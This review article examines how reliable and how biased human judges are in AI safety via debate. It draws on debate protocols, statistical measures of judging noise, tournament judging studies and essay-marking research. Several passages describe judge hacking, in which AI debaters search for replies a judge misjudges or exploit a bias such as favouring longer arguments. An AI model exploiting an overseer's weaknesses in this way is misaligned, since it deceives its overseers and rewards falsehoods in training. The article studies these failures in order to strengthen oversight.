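# Reliability and Bias of Human Judges in Adversarial AI Oversight

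## What the judge does in AI debate, and how judging error is measured

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Training then rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Debate is a form of adversarial oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems argue against or criticise each other so that a weaker judge can find flaws in their claims.

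Debate is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training AI models on human ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell good output from bad, this training teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. In a debate, an opponent with every incentive to find the flaw in an answer does so, and the judge only has to recognise the flaw as real once it is pointed out. Whether the method works depends on how well people can do this.

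### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original protocol in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The judge's instructions can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, users can skip the debate and read only the answers.

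"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first agent has no answer, Bali wins. A judge who stopped reading one statement earlier would have picked Alaska. The debate doesn't cover every consideration, only the line of argument on which each side thinks it can win. Similarly, a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better, even though it follows only one of an enormous number of possible paths.

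Later researchers changed most details of the debate setup. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges took part in the debate. After each round they wrote questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to stop. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), both debaters wrote at the same time, because speaking second can be an advantage. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one AI player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times on each case, and each player's reward is its share of the votes, so a solver that wins six of the eight gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

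In the 2018 proposal, neither debater has to lie, because both may argue for the same answer. Many experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. This lets the experimenters count the judge's mistakes, but it makes the lying somewhat artificial, since the debater is assigned to do it.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

A judge may get 80% of debates right because the debaters challenge each other, or just because the judge has heard from someone who knows the subject. To separate these explanations, Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline called consultancy. The judge still sees two possible answers but talks to a single consultant, whom the experimenters assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge and consultant take turns until the judge ends the session. The consultant gets twice a debater's word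 allowance, so a round of either protocol contains the same amount of argument.

Consultancy has been described as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person judges a single source whose honesty has not been established, but ordinary RLHF does not order the model to mislead, while consultancy does so in half of the sessions. That makes consultancy a harsh and perhaps unfair baseline, because ordering a consultant to defend wrong answers lowers the baseline and makes debate look better by comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for an answer it produced itself. Others have tried double consultancy, which adds a second adviser who works independently of the first. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human judges under such protocols, notes that the inventors of double consultancy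 found it the strongest of their baselines. A ten-point lead for debate over consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of consultancy was used.

### Where the argument leans on the judge

Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a liar should lose to an equally able opponent, and two agents trained against each other should end up honest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year, restates the assumption, then asks whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

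The claim depends on the judge as well as the liar and the refuter, because a refutation only counts if the judge accepts it. A lie still wins if the judge did not follow the refutation, even one that would satisfy every expert in the field. The claim may therefore be true with one judge and false with another.

In their theory of debate, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a function H that takes a short input and returns yes or no. Working alone, the judge can settle a question q only if H(q) gives the answer. A judge who checks a proposed answer x can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes". With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and with enough turns the judge can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which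 is thought to include problems far harder than H could solve alone.

That is a lot of leverage, but it depends on H judging correctly for every y. Suppose Alice's answer is right and H misjudges just one of the thousand replies open to Bob. Alice loses one debate in a thousand if Bob replies at random, but every debate if he has trained until he finds that reply. A judge's error rate on ordinary arguments is therefore a poor guide to the error rate against debaters who look for mistakes, a practice that Carro and colleagues, among others, call judge hacking.

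In the 2018 paper's only experiment, two AI debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple neural network, saw only the six pixels they revealed in turn. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In debates between an honest player and a liar, it sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. The two figures are not quite comparable, because in debate the judge chose between two labels instead of ten, but the liar won if any of the nine wrong labels worked. Errors on random pixels were scattered over the digits, while successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because the judge easily mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could never point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had ink.

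Irving and colleagues themselves list ways that human judges depart from H. Their first concern is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge strongly believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise the judge rejects, and a single line of argument leaves no room to establish every premise. A judge may also have to check an inference full of terms from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, or may understand any three consecutive statements of a long debate and still fail to follow the whole. It is also unnatural for judges to apply the rule that refuting one point is enough to win, even if the opponent has made another, more moving point that nobody has answered. A judge "may be tempted to still believe the convincing point". Irving and colleagues distinguish between failures, writing that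 "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous", and they regard these problems as questions for experiment.

### Are people good enough?

A year later, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focused on the judge. It describes debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Debate improves a judge who has biases but gives them up when they are exposed, because the opposing debater will expose them. But if a judge gladly accepts whatever reinforces a prejudice, debaters will learn to supply it, and the result is worse than if the judge had never heard them. On this view, debate moves judges towards the truth if their ability is above some threshold, and away from it otherwise.

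Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition. They say the region in between could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They don't guess which side of the threshold people are on, but they hope some people will turn out to be "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who consistently beat professionals at predicting world events.

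Much of their paper is about how to test this. Debate is meant for questions without a known answer, but an experiment needs known answers so that researchers can mark the judge's verdicts. The wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. Those defending the wrong answer must also lie well, since catching clumsy liars doesn't show that a judge can catch practised ones. That last condition is hard to meet with human debaters, who may lie badly because they lack practice or are reluctant to lie.

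Their own informal trials, on theoretical computer science with laypeople as judges, show how a judge can fail without being biased. In one debate, the question was whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. Even the layperson who had sat through the exchange misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, they let the judge interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that poor communication causes some of the errors that look like poor judgement.

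The questions are still open. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* agenda builds its list of research problems on Irving and Askell's. It names idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the ways human judges could introduce systematic error into training.

### AI models in the judge's seat

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, and training requires many of them. Irving and colleagues planned to have people judge some debates and to train a model on those verdicts to judge the rest. Many current experiments use no human judges. Kenton and colleagues use a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, and Elasky and colleagues always use the weaker of two AI models. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge, collecting 507 decisions from humans and more than 75,000 from AI models.

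Results from AI judges do not automatically apply to human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say that a model can stand in for human judges only if human judgements have limited systematic error relative to the truth and the simulated judge has limited systematic error relative to the humans. An experiment that scores an off-the-shelf AI judge against an answer key may reveal a good deal about debate, but it measures neither of these errors.

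### Bias and noise

Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic error because they expect random errors to cancel out over training. Applying that distinction requires a way to tell the two apart in data.

The error in a numerical judgement is the judgement minus the true value. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Mean squared error is exactly bias² + noise², as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. Someone who had seen five of the shots could roughly predict where a sixth would land.

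Suppose two AI systems debate how many of 100 contracts contain a certain defect, and the true number is 60. Five judges read the debate and estimate 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78. Their errors are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, so the bias, or mean error, is 10. The mean squared error is 132, of which 100 is the squared bias and 32 is the scatter of the estimates around their own mean. Averaging the estimates of several judges reduces only the scatter. The average of four judges drawn independently from a large pool with this bias and scatter has an expected squared error of 100 + 32/4 = 108, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 100.

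The same equation applies when the verdict is a choice between two sides. If a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and p is the share of possible judges who would get a particular debate right, then the average error has size 1 − p and the variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p). Bias² plus noise² is therefore (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which equals 1 − p, the error rate. With p = 0.7, the error rate of 0.30 splits into 0.09 of bias² and 0.21 of noise². With p = 0.3, the noise² is still 0.21 but the bias² is 0.49. A majority vote of many judges would decide the first debate correctly and the second wrongly, even though the judges disagree with each other equally in both.

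One can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several judges the same case and looking at how much their judgements vary. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. At one insurance company, the executives expected underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the audit found a difference of about 55%. Because noise is variation across a set of judgements, a reader can't detect it in a single verdict, though they can sometimes spot a bias in one.

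strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the three kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish in their book on the subject. Level noise is variation in how high or low different judges score on average, such as the gap between a harsh and a lenient sentencer. Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, like a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. An invented table shows how to pull them apart. Three judges state, from 0 to 100, how likely they think it is that the first debater is right.

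| | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 30 | 55 | 65 | 50 |
| Judge 2 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 60 |
| Judge 3 | 45 | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Debate's average | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

The variance of the three scores within each debate averages 83⅓. Most of this, 66⅔, is level noise, which arises because Judge 1 averages ten points below the overall average and Judge 3 ten points above, as the right-hand column shows. Examiners call a stable tendency of this kind severity. The remaining 16⅔ is pattern noise. For instance, Judge 1 gave debate 2 a score of 55, whereas the debate's average and the judge's severity together predict 50.

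If Judge 3 read debate 1 again a month later and answered 55 instead of 45, that shift would be occasion noise. The table has only one reading per judge and debate, so any occasion noise is included in the 16⅔. Separating it requires having the same people judge the same debate twice, which is difficult in practice because people remember their earlier answers.

### How much judges agree

The simplest measure for verdicts is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two judges pick the same side. It can be very misleading because it includes agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two judges rule on the same 100 AI-written answers, and each accepts 90 and rejects 10. They both accept 82, both reject 2, and split on 16, so they agree on 84%. But two judges who each accepted 90% of answers at random would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

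Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If the same two judges had each accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Two studies with different mixes of cases may therefore report different kappas even if their judges are equally careful, so kappa should be reported with the base rates.

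Plain accuracy has the same defect. One of the AI models that Elasky and colleagues used to write answers solves about 74% of the programming problems when it works alone, so a judge who accepted its every answer would be right about 74% of the time and would never catch an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges with macro-F1, which weighs performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. Kenton and colleagues use a correlation between verdict and truth for similar reasons. Experiments that put the right answer on either side at random avoid this problem, since a judge who always sides with the first debater will be right only half the time.

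Scores on a scale call for a different measure, the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + noise²)

In the table, the debates' averages of 40, 60 and 80 have a variance of 266⅔. Dividing this by its sum with the noise variance (266⅔ + 83⅓) gives an intraclass correlation of 0.76. If only the ranking of the debates matters, level noise can be left out, because a judge who scores every debate ten points too low ranks them just as well. The correlation then rises to 0.94. The usual estimators, which correct for the small number of judges and debates, give 0.76 and 0.91. Published studies use both versions, so a high intraclass correlation may or may not count differences in judges' severity as noise.

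The intraclass correlation depends on the cases as well as on the judges. If the debates' averages in the table were closer together, at 55, 60 and 65, and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would drop to 0.17, even though the judges would be just as consistent. The same judges can therefore look unreliable on close contests and excellent on a set of lopsided ones.

### How much a judge's confidence is worth

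A judge who can say "90% sure" gives more information than one who only names a winner, provided the stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. The Brier score is one test of this. For each case, it takes the probability the judge gave to one of the answers, subtracts 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares across cases, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

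A judge who gets seven debates out of ten right might claim 90% confidence in every verdict. The squared error is then (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each correct verdict and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.25. The judge is more accurate than chance but scores no better than someone who claims 50% confidence every time. If the same judge had claimed 70% each time, the average would have been 0.21.

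Michael and colleagues instead scored their judges with a logarithmic rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer and subtracts 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate. This rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Without the length penalty, a judge scores −0.15 for putting 90% on the right answer, −1 for putting 50% on each, and −3.3 for putting 90% on the wrong one. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic rule are proper scoring rules, meaning that judges do best on average by reporting what they believe.

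A calibration curve groups a judge's verdicts by stated confidence and plots the share in each group that were right. For example, a judge might give 40 verdicts at 60% confidence and get 24 right, 40 at 80% and get 28 right, and 20 at 95% and get 16 right. This judge is well calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident at the higher levels, with 70% accuracy at 80% confidence and 80% accuracy at 95%. The curve starts on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and then falls below it. Michael and colleagues report roughly this shape for human judges of debates, who were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident at the high end.

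A judge who always says 50% on questions with two equally likely answers is perfectly calibrated but useless. Confidence ratings can also be mistaken for probabilities. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100, but on a two-way choice a judge with no confidence will still be right about half the time. These ratings can rank verdicts by confidence, but they are not probabilities and need converting before they can be used in a Brier score.

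### Perfect agreement, wrong answers

Unlike the Brier score and the calibration curve, percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation can be calculated without an answer key, which makes them easy to collect and to overrate. They measure reliability (how far judgements of the same case agree), not validity (how far the judgements match the truth).

In twenty hypothetical debates, the right answer is A ten times and B ten times, and two judges both unknowingly favour whichever debater writes more. The liar writes more in twelve of the debates, six with each right answer. The judges return identical verdicts, so their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they are wrong in twelve debates out of twenty. If the liars notice the bias and write more every time, agreement stays at 100% and accuracy falls to zero. Adding a third judge with the same bias would not change the verdicts,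 though it might make people more confident in them.

The rate at which two judges agree sets upper and lower limits on their average accuracy. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. So if they agree on a share a of the cases, their average accuracy must be between (1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2. For the two judges who agreed on 84 answers out of 100, the range is 8% to 92%. Judges who often disagree therefore cannot all be accurate, whatever their credentials. High agreement proves little, though, because both judges may be wrong in the cases where they agree. Debate tournaments and essay marking have no answer key, so their long records of agreement can yield only a range like this one, unless other evidence narrows it.

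## How consistent and impartial debate tournament judges are

Students argued assigned sides in front of judges long before anyone proposed that AI systems do so, and many tournaments publish their results. Researchers have used these results to study how often judges disagree about the same debate and whether they favour some debaters for reasons other than their arguments. Disagreement is fairly easy to measure, but favouritism is hard to measure because one group of debaters may lose more often than another even if every judge is fair.

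### Ballots, points and panels

The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) describes how this American college championship worked when it began in 1947. In the first five rounds, judges named a winner and awarded points. The sixteen strongest teams then advanced to elimination rounds with at least three judges each, and the judges split 3–2 in the final. Many tournaments still work similarly. *District-Specific Reminders*, from one American high-school event, tells judges to expect one judge per debate in the preliminary rounds and panels after that.

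Judges give individual debaters points, usually called speaker points, which tournaments use to break ties and give out awards. Some judges are harsher than others, so points from different rooms are not quite comparable without an adjustment for severity. After the first round or two, most large tournaments match teams with similar records. Debaters call this power-pairing, and it makes bias much harder to detect.

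Panels differ in whether the judges talk before they vote. At a tournament run by Tufts (2017), three judges filled out their ballots without conferring. Judges do confer at the world and European university championships, which use the British Parliamentary format. Two teams of two speak for the motion and two against, and the judges rank the four teams from first to fourth. According to *Words Matter?* (Nguyễn, 2021), a chair and usually two to four other judges each settle on a ranking alone, then discuss it and try to agree. If time runs out, they vote, and the chair breaks ties. The chair then settles a score from 50 to 100 for each speaker, and each team's combined score must be higher than that of the team ranked below it.

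### How often panels split

When judges vote separately, their ballots show how often they disagree. Records from the National Debate Tournament (2011) list three votes for each preliminary debate. One team from Baylor University won five of its eight debates, three of them by 2–1. If one more judge had voted against the team in each of those three, it would have finished 2–6. *Judges Ballots 2012* (National Debate Tournament, 2012) records a 3–2 split in that year's final. These cases are too few to establish how often judges disagree, and finals are presumably closer than most debates.

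British Parliamentary results are less informative because the panel announces only its final ranking. Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon avoided this problem by collecting each judge's private ranking before the discussion. Their study, in the *Monash Debating Review* (2014), covers the 20 preliminary debates of an invitational tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. The judges were among the best too, and 13 of the 16 had qualified to judge elimination rounds at a world championship. Barnes and McPartlon also recruited 40 staff and students who had never done competitive debating, gave them about half an hour of instruction, and had panels of three rank the same debates.

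To measure disagreement, they broke each ranking of four teams into six comparisons between two teams (did A beat B, did A beat C, and so on). For each pair of judges on a three-judge panel, they counted the comparisons on which the two disagreed, then added up the three counts. A comparison that splits the panel 2–1 adds 2 to the total, because two of the three pairs disagree, so the maximum is 12. The first row below gives the averages they reported, and the other rows are calculated from it.

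| | Experienced judges | Lay judges | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement, from 0 to 12 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Two-team comparisons that split the panel 2–1 | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Comparisons on which any two judges agree | 67% | 64% | 51% |
| Kappa | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

When three expert judges compared two teams, they split about half the time. No expert panel agreed on the whole ranking before discussion, and about 30% of panels had a large disagreement (8 or more). The sample is small because some judges filled in their forms incorrectly, and the reported percentages are consistent with only 17 usable panels.

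With an agreement rate of 67%, these judges can't have been more than about 84% accurate on average, even if every debate had a correct ranking, and they could have been much less accurate. However, the organisers had invited only very strong teams, and close contests make any judges look less reliable.

Experience seems to have made little difference to agreement, and the gap between experienced and lay judges was not statistically significant. Although two of the four finalists would have been different if the lay panels had decided the tournament, the final rankings of lay and expert panels differed on at most one comparison out of six in 44% of cases, and on exactly two in another 28%. In five debates with two separate lay panels, the panels' final rankings differed on an average of 0.8 comparisons, compared with 3 for random rankings. Panels may be much more consistent than their members,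 though five debates is a small sample.

Experts also changed their minds more during the discussions. Their private rankings differed from their panel's final ranking on an average of 1.8 comparisons, compared with 1.3 for lay judges, even though the experts had started slightly closer together. Barnes and McPartlon don't know why. Discussion may help experts notice deeper points, or it may lead them to abandon good first impressions.

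### Which side the team is on

Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, looked for bias by debaters' region, side of the topic and sex at the Tournament of Champions, an American high-school championship, from 2004 to 2009. They used a binomial choice model, which estimates how much each factor shifts the probability of a win rather than a loss. To allow for differences in skill, they used predictions based on transitivity, which assumes that if team A beat team B and B beat C, then A should beat C. They found bias by region and by side, but not by sex.

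A significant number of results were non-transitive, meaning that A beat B and B beat C, but C beat A. Henson and Dorasil suggest that region and side bias may explain this. They may well be right, but noise alone can also produce such results. Suppose the stronger of any two teams wins 75% of the time and the judges are unbiased. If three teams all meet each other, the chance that the results form a circle is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. If the judges flipped coins, it would be 25%. A circle can also arise without any judging error, if C's strategy happens to work well against A's. Non-transitive results therefore show that something other than a fixed level of skill decides debates, but they don't show what it is.

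Their method is also better suited to detecting effects of side and region than effects of sex. A team argues both sides during a tournament and meets judges from different places, so its results in one situation help predict its results in another. The debaters' sex doesn't change between rounds. If every judge marked women down a little, the women's earlier results would already include the penalty, and the model would partly count it as weaker debating. The null result on sex is therefore weaker evidence than the positive results on side and region.

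A side can also win more often because the topic favours it. HHIV's *Motion Statistics* (2021) reports the average points, out of 3, that government and opposition teams earned at one British Parliamentary tournament. On a motion about how media companies should fund themselves, the two sides scored almost the same, with 1.54 for government and 1.46 for opposition. On the next motion, about keeping supreme court justices anonymous, government teams averaged 1.15 and opposition teams 1.85 over 26 debates. If the rankings had been random, a gap that large would appear on fewer than one motion in a hundred. Both results came from the same tournament, so the second gap probably has more to do with the motion than with a general preference for the opposition.

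Some of the advantage does persist across motions. In Barnes and McPartlon's data, the second opposition team, which speaks last, tended to do well and the first government team badly. They found the same pattern in seven years of results from their tournament and in the 2014 world championship. Lay judges showed it even more strongly than experts, which suggests that it isn't a habit judges pick up from the debating community. It could be a bias, or the last team may give better speeches because it has heard everyone else. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by playing recorded speeches to different judges in different orders, as some experiments on AI debate have done with written arguments.

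### Judges from home

Falkenstien, in *Rooting for the Home Team*, asked whether teams at two world championships, in Manila and Berlin, did better in front of judges from their own region (North America, Europe or Australasia). The debates were early elimination rounds, in which two of the four teams advance. The strongest results concern independent adjudicators, the experienced judges whom organisers select and subsidise. In Berlin, teams advanced 21% of the time with no independent adjudicator from their region, 52% with one, and 60% with two or more. Across both championships, when a panel had at least two judges from one team's region and none from another's, the first team advanced 64% of the time and the second 20%.

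These differences are very large, but they don't look like conscious cheating, because teams with two judges from home had no advantage over opponents with one. In 26 such match-ups, each side advanced exactly half the time. Falkenstien's explanation is that judges find familiar arguments and speaking styles a little more persuasive. This does little harm if somebody on the panel makes the case for each team, but a team with no advocate drops out of the discussion early.

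The other possibility is that some regions had better teams. North American teams made up 55% of the teams unrepresented on lopsided panels and none of the well-represented ones. If they were weaker in those two years, impartial judges would have produced similar figures. Falkenstien thinks this unlikely, noting that lower-seeded teams caused upsets 40% of the time when they had a judge from their region, against 25% when they didn't. But that difference could easily be chance (p = .55). The significance tests also treat teams as independent, although only two of the four teams in each debate can advance.

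A better test would compare the same team in front of panels with and without a judge from home, with the judges assigned at random. It would be better still to have judges from several places score the same performance separately, because they would all be judging identical quality. Outside debating, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 evaluations by experts on international panels. The experts gave significantly higher scores to their compatriots, except on panels that discarded the extreme scores, where the favouritism was generally insignificant. Together with Henson and Dorasil's result, this makes home bias the most believable of the biases reported in debate judging. Its size is much less certain, and I would not expect a properly controlled study to find a gap as large as 64% against 20%.

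### Why women score lower

Emma Pierson, in the *Monash Debating Review* (2013), analysed 35,062 speaker scores from thirteen European university championships and one world championship. Men scored 1.2 points a round higher than women on average, and with this much data the difference is certainly not due to chance. But women outscored men at the 2002 and 2003 European championships. Women also scored 0.6 points above their usual level on motions related to gender. This could be because they knew more about these topics or because judges gave them more credit for the same arguments, but the scores don't show which.

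Pierson first considered whether experience explained the gender gap in scores. Each additional European championship a speaker had attended was associated with about 1.8 more points per round, so men would need to have attended about two-thirds of a championship more than women, on average, to explain the whole gap. Men did have more experience, partly because they were 17% more likely to return, but not enough to account for all of it. This measure of experience is crude because it ignores smaller tournaments. Adjusting for experience could also hide bias, since women's lack of experience is partly a result of bias if unfair judging drives some of them out of debating.

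Pierson also compared the scores each judge gave with the scores the same speakers received from other judges, and checked whether the difference depended on the speaker's gender. After correcting for the number of judges tested, no individual judge showed a significant preference. But without that correction, 20% of the judges at one championship and 17% at another passed the usual 5% threshold, well above what chance would produce. Among 17 judges who attended both championships, those who scored men relatively high at one tended to do so at the other (p = .03).

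This suggests that judges differ in how they respond to men and women, but it isn't quite evidence that they cause the gap. If some judges consistently favour men and others favour women, the result is mostly pattern noise. Judges would cause the gap only if they leaned in the same direction overall, and comparing them with each other can't reveal a lean they all share. Pierson describes the evidence that judges contribute to the gap as far weaker than the evidence that the gap exists.

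High-school debating in the United States shows a similar gap. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* summarises a 2016 study by Tartakovsky of 89 tournaments in a one-against-one format. Women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win a preliminary debate, and 2.5 to 3 points less likely after controls that included graduation year and school. Women who debated in their second year of high school were also 2.5 points less likely than men to continue into their third. Having a female judge made no difference to women's results, but this doesn't rule out bias, because female judges may share it.

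The gap was 5.7 points in the first two rounds, where pairings are random, and about half that in later, power-paired rounds. Tartakovsky gives two explanations. If women are less experienced on average, they will do worst against random opponents and better once they face opponents with similar records. Alternatively, if a judge's bias makes a strong woman lose an early round, she then meets weaker opponents and beats them, so the later rounds make the judging look fairer than it is. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

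Power-pairing can also make fair judging look biased. *Punished for Doing Well* simulated British Parliamentary tournaments with unbiased judges and found that ranking teams by their results still favours weaker teams over stronger ones. Weak teams soon meet other weak teams and collect points from them, while strong teams have to earn theirs against strong opponents. Weaker teams' speaker points then look unfairly low compared with their inflated results. Real tournaments showed an apparent bias of this kind against teams that spoke English as a second language, but it almost entirely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the pairings.

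Nguyễn analyzed 39,168 speaker scores from European and world championships and found that men scored only 0.056 standard deviations higher than women on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man outscored a randomly chosen woman about 51.6% of the time. The gap almost disappeared among speakers in the same debate, so most of it came from women being in weaker rooms. This doesn't rule out bias, since biased scores in early rounds could have put them there. Having more women on the panel didn't change the gap. Female chairs gave the same speakers scores about 0.05 standard deviations lower than male chairs did, but they were equally strict with men and women.

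Unlike the others, Nguyễn also looked at what debaters said. In 984 transcribed speeches with scores, women scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than men, and the gap vanished after controls for factors such as institution, native language, speaking position and topic. Women used more hedges ("sort of", "a little bit") and more fillers such as "um", and both were associated with lower scores. Nguyễn concludes that the gap comes mainly from how women speak rather than from discrimination, but concedes that judging standards may have evolved to reward what men do well. A judge who deducts points for every "um" applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule lowers women's scores more, for a habit that has little to do with the quality of their arguments.

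Myles, in *Gender Bias in High School Congressional Debate Scores*, found little difference between girls' and boys' results. In Congressional Debate, students debate proposed laws in a mock legislature and several judges score each of them. Myles sorted 493 entries at 21 Ohio tournaments into the top, middle and bottom third of each event. About 31% of girls and 33% of boys finished in the top third, and girls won 12 of the 21 events. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is around 8 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with no gap or with one as large as in Lincoln-Douglas debate. Myles did not adjust for experience, so if the girls were more experienced than the boys, similar results could hide a bias against them.

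Several debate formats show a real gender gap in results, but the evidence that judges cause it is weak. More tournament records probably won't settle the question, because women and men give different speeches, and any adjustment for that difference risks removing some of the bias too. None of these tournament studies ran the experiment Pierson proposes, which keeps the speech the same and changes only the speaker's gender. If judges were randomly assigned to hear the same text from a male or a female speaker, neither skill nor drop-out could explain a difference in scores.

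### The better argument and the true answer

Home region and gender won't matter much when someone judges two AI systems by their written arguments. A preference for familiar styles of argument could matter, and so could a dislike of hedging, especially if an honest debater hedges because the evidence is uncertain. Disagreement between judges is more directly relevant, since expert judges who heard the same speeches were far from unanimous about who had argued better.

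Tournament judges are not trying to find out which side is right. The organisers assign the sides, and many motions have no correct answer. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements, one judge at an American college tournament promises never to accept or reject a substantive argument because of personal knowledge or values. British Parliamentary judges may use the general knowledge of a well-informed newspaper reader, but not any expertise of their own. Barnes and McPartlon told their lay judges to try to forget which side they agreed with.

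Tournament records can show how noisy judges are and whom they favour, but a judge with a perfect record might still be bad at picking the true answer. If a debater defends a falsehood skilfully and the opponent misses the flaw, a tournament judge who recognises the flaw only through specialist knowledge is supposed to vote for the falsehood anyway. In AI debate, that vote would be a mistake, and training would reward the AI that defended the falsehood.

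## How far examiners disagree when marking essays

Marking an essay is a lot like judging a debate, because both mean reducing an extended argument to a number, usually without a single correct answer to check it against. Unlike tournament organisers, exam boards can give the same script (one candidate's written answers) to dozens of people without telling them that anyone else is marking it. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) traces worries about essay marking back to the 1880s. It describes an early study in which Starch and Elliott (1912) sent copies of a single English paper to 142 teachers, who gave it anything from 50 to 98 marks out of 100.

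### Rater effects

Researchers call examiners raters, and they call the patterns of error in an individual rater's marks rater effects. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, describes severity as the most pervasive and damaging of these. A severe examiner might give 12, 15 and 18 to three essays that most colleagues would give 14, 17 and 20. This is level noise, and it becomes unfair when only some candidates get the severe examiner. Lunz, Stahl and Wright, who studied the marking of laboratory slides, concluded that judges "cannot be trained, cajoled or coerced into judging with exactly the same severity".

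Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Brown (1995) found that, on a Japanese-language test for Australian tour guides, language teachers were less willing than people from the tourist industry to give very high or very low scores. An examiner with this tendency marks the best candidates too low and the weakest too high, while the average mark looks normal.

Halo occurs when an examiner's impression of one quality affects their judgement of others. Someone who admires an essay's vocabulary may overrate its evidence. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013) note in *A review of literature on marking reliability research* that the mark for one answer may also depend on the same candidate's answers to unrelated questions. Halo is hard to measure because many of the qualities that examiners score separately are in fact correlated (Eckes and Jin, 2022). Similar marks for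 style and argument may mean only that the candidate is good at both.

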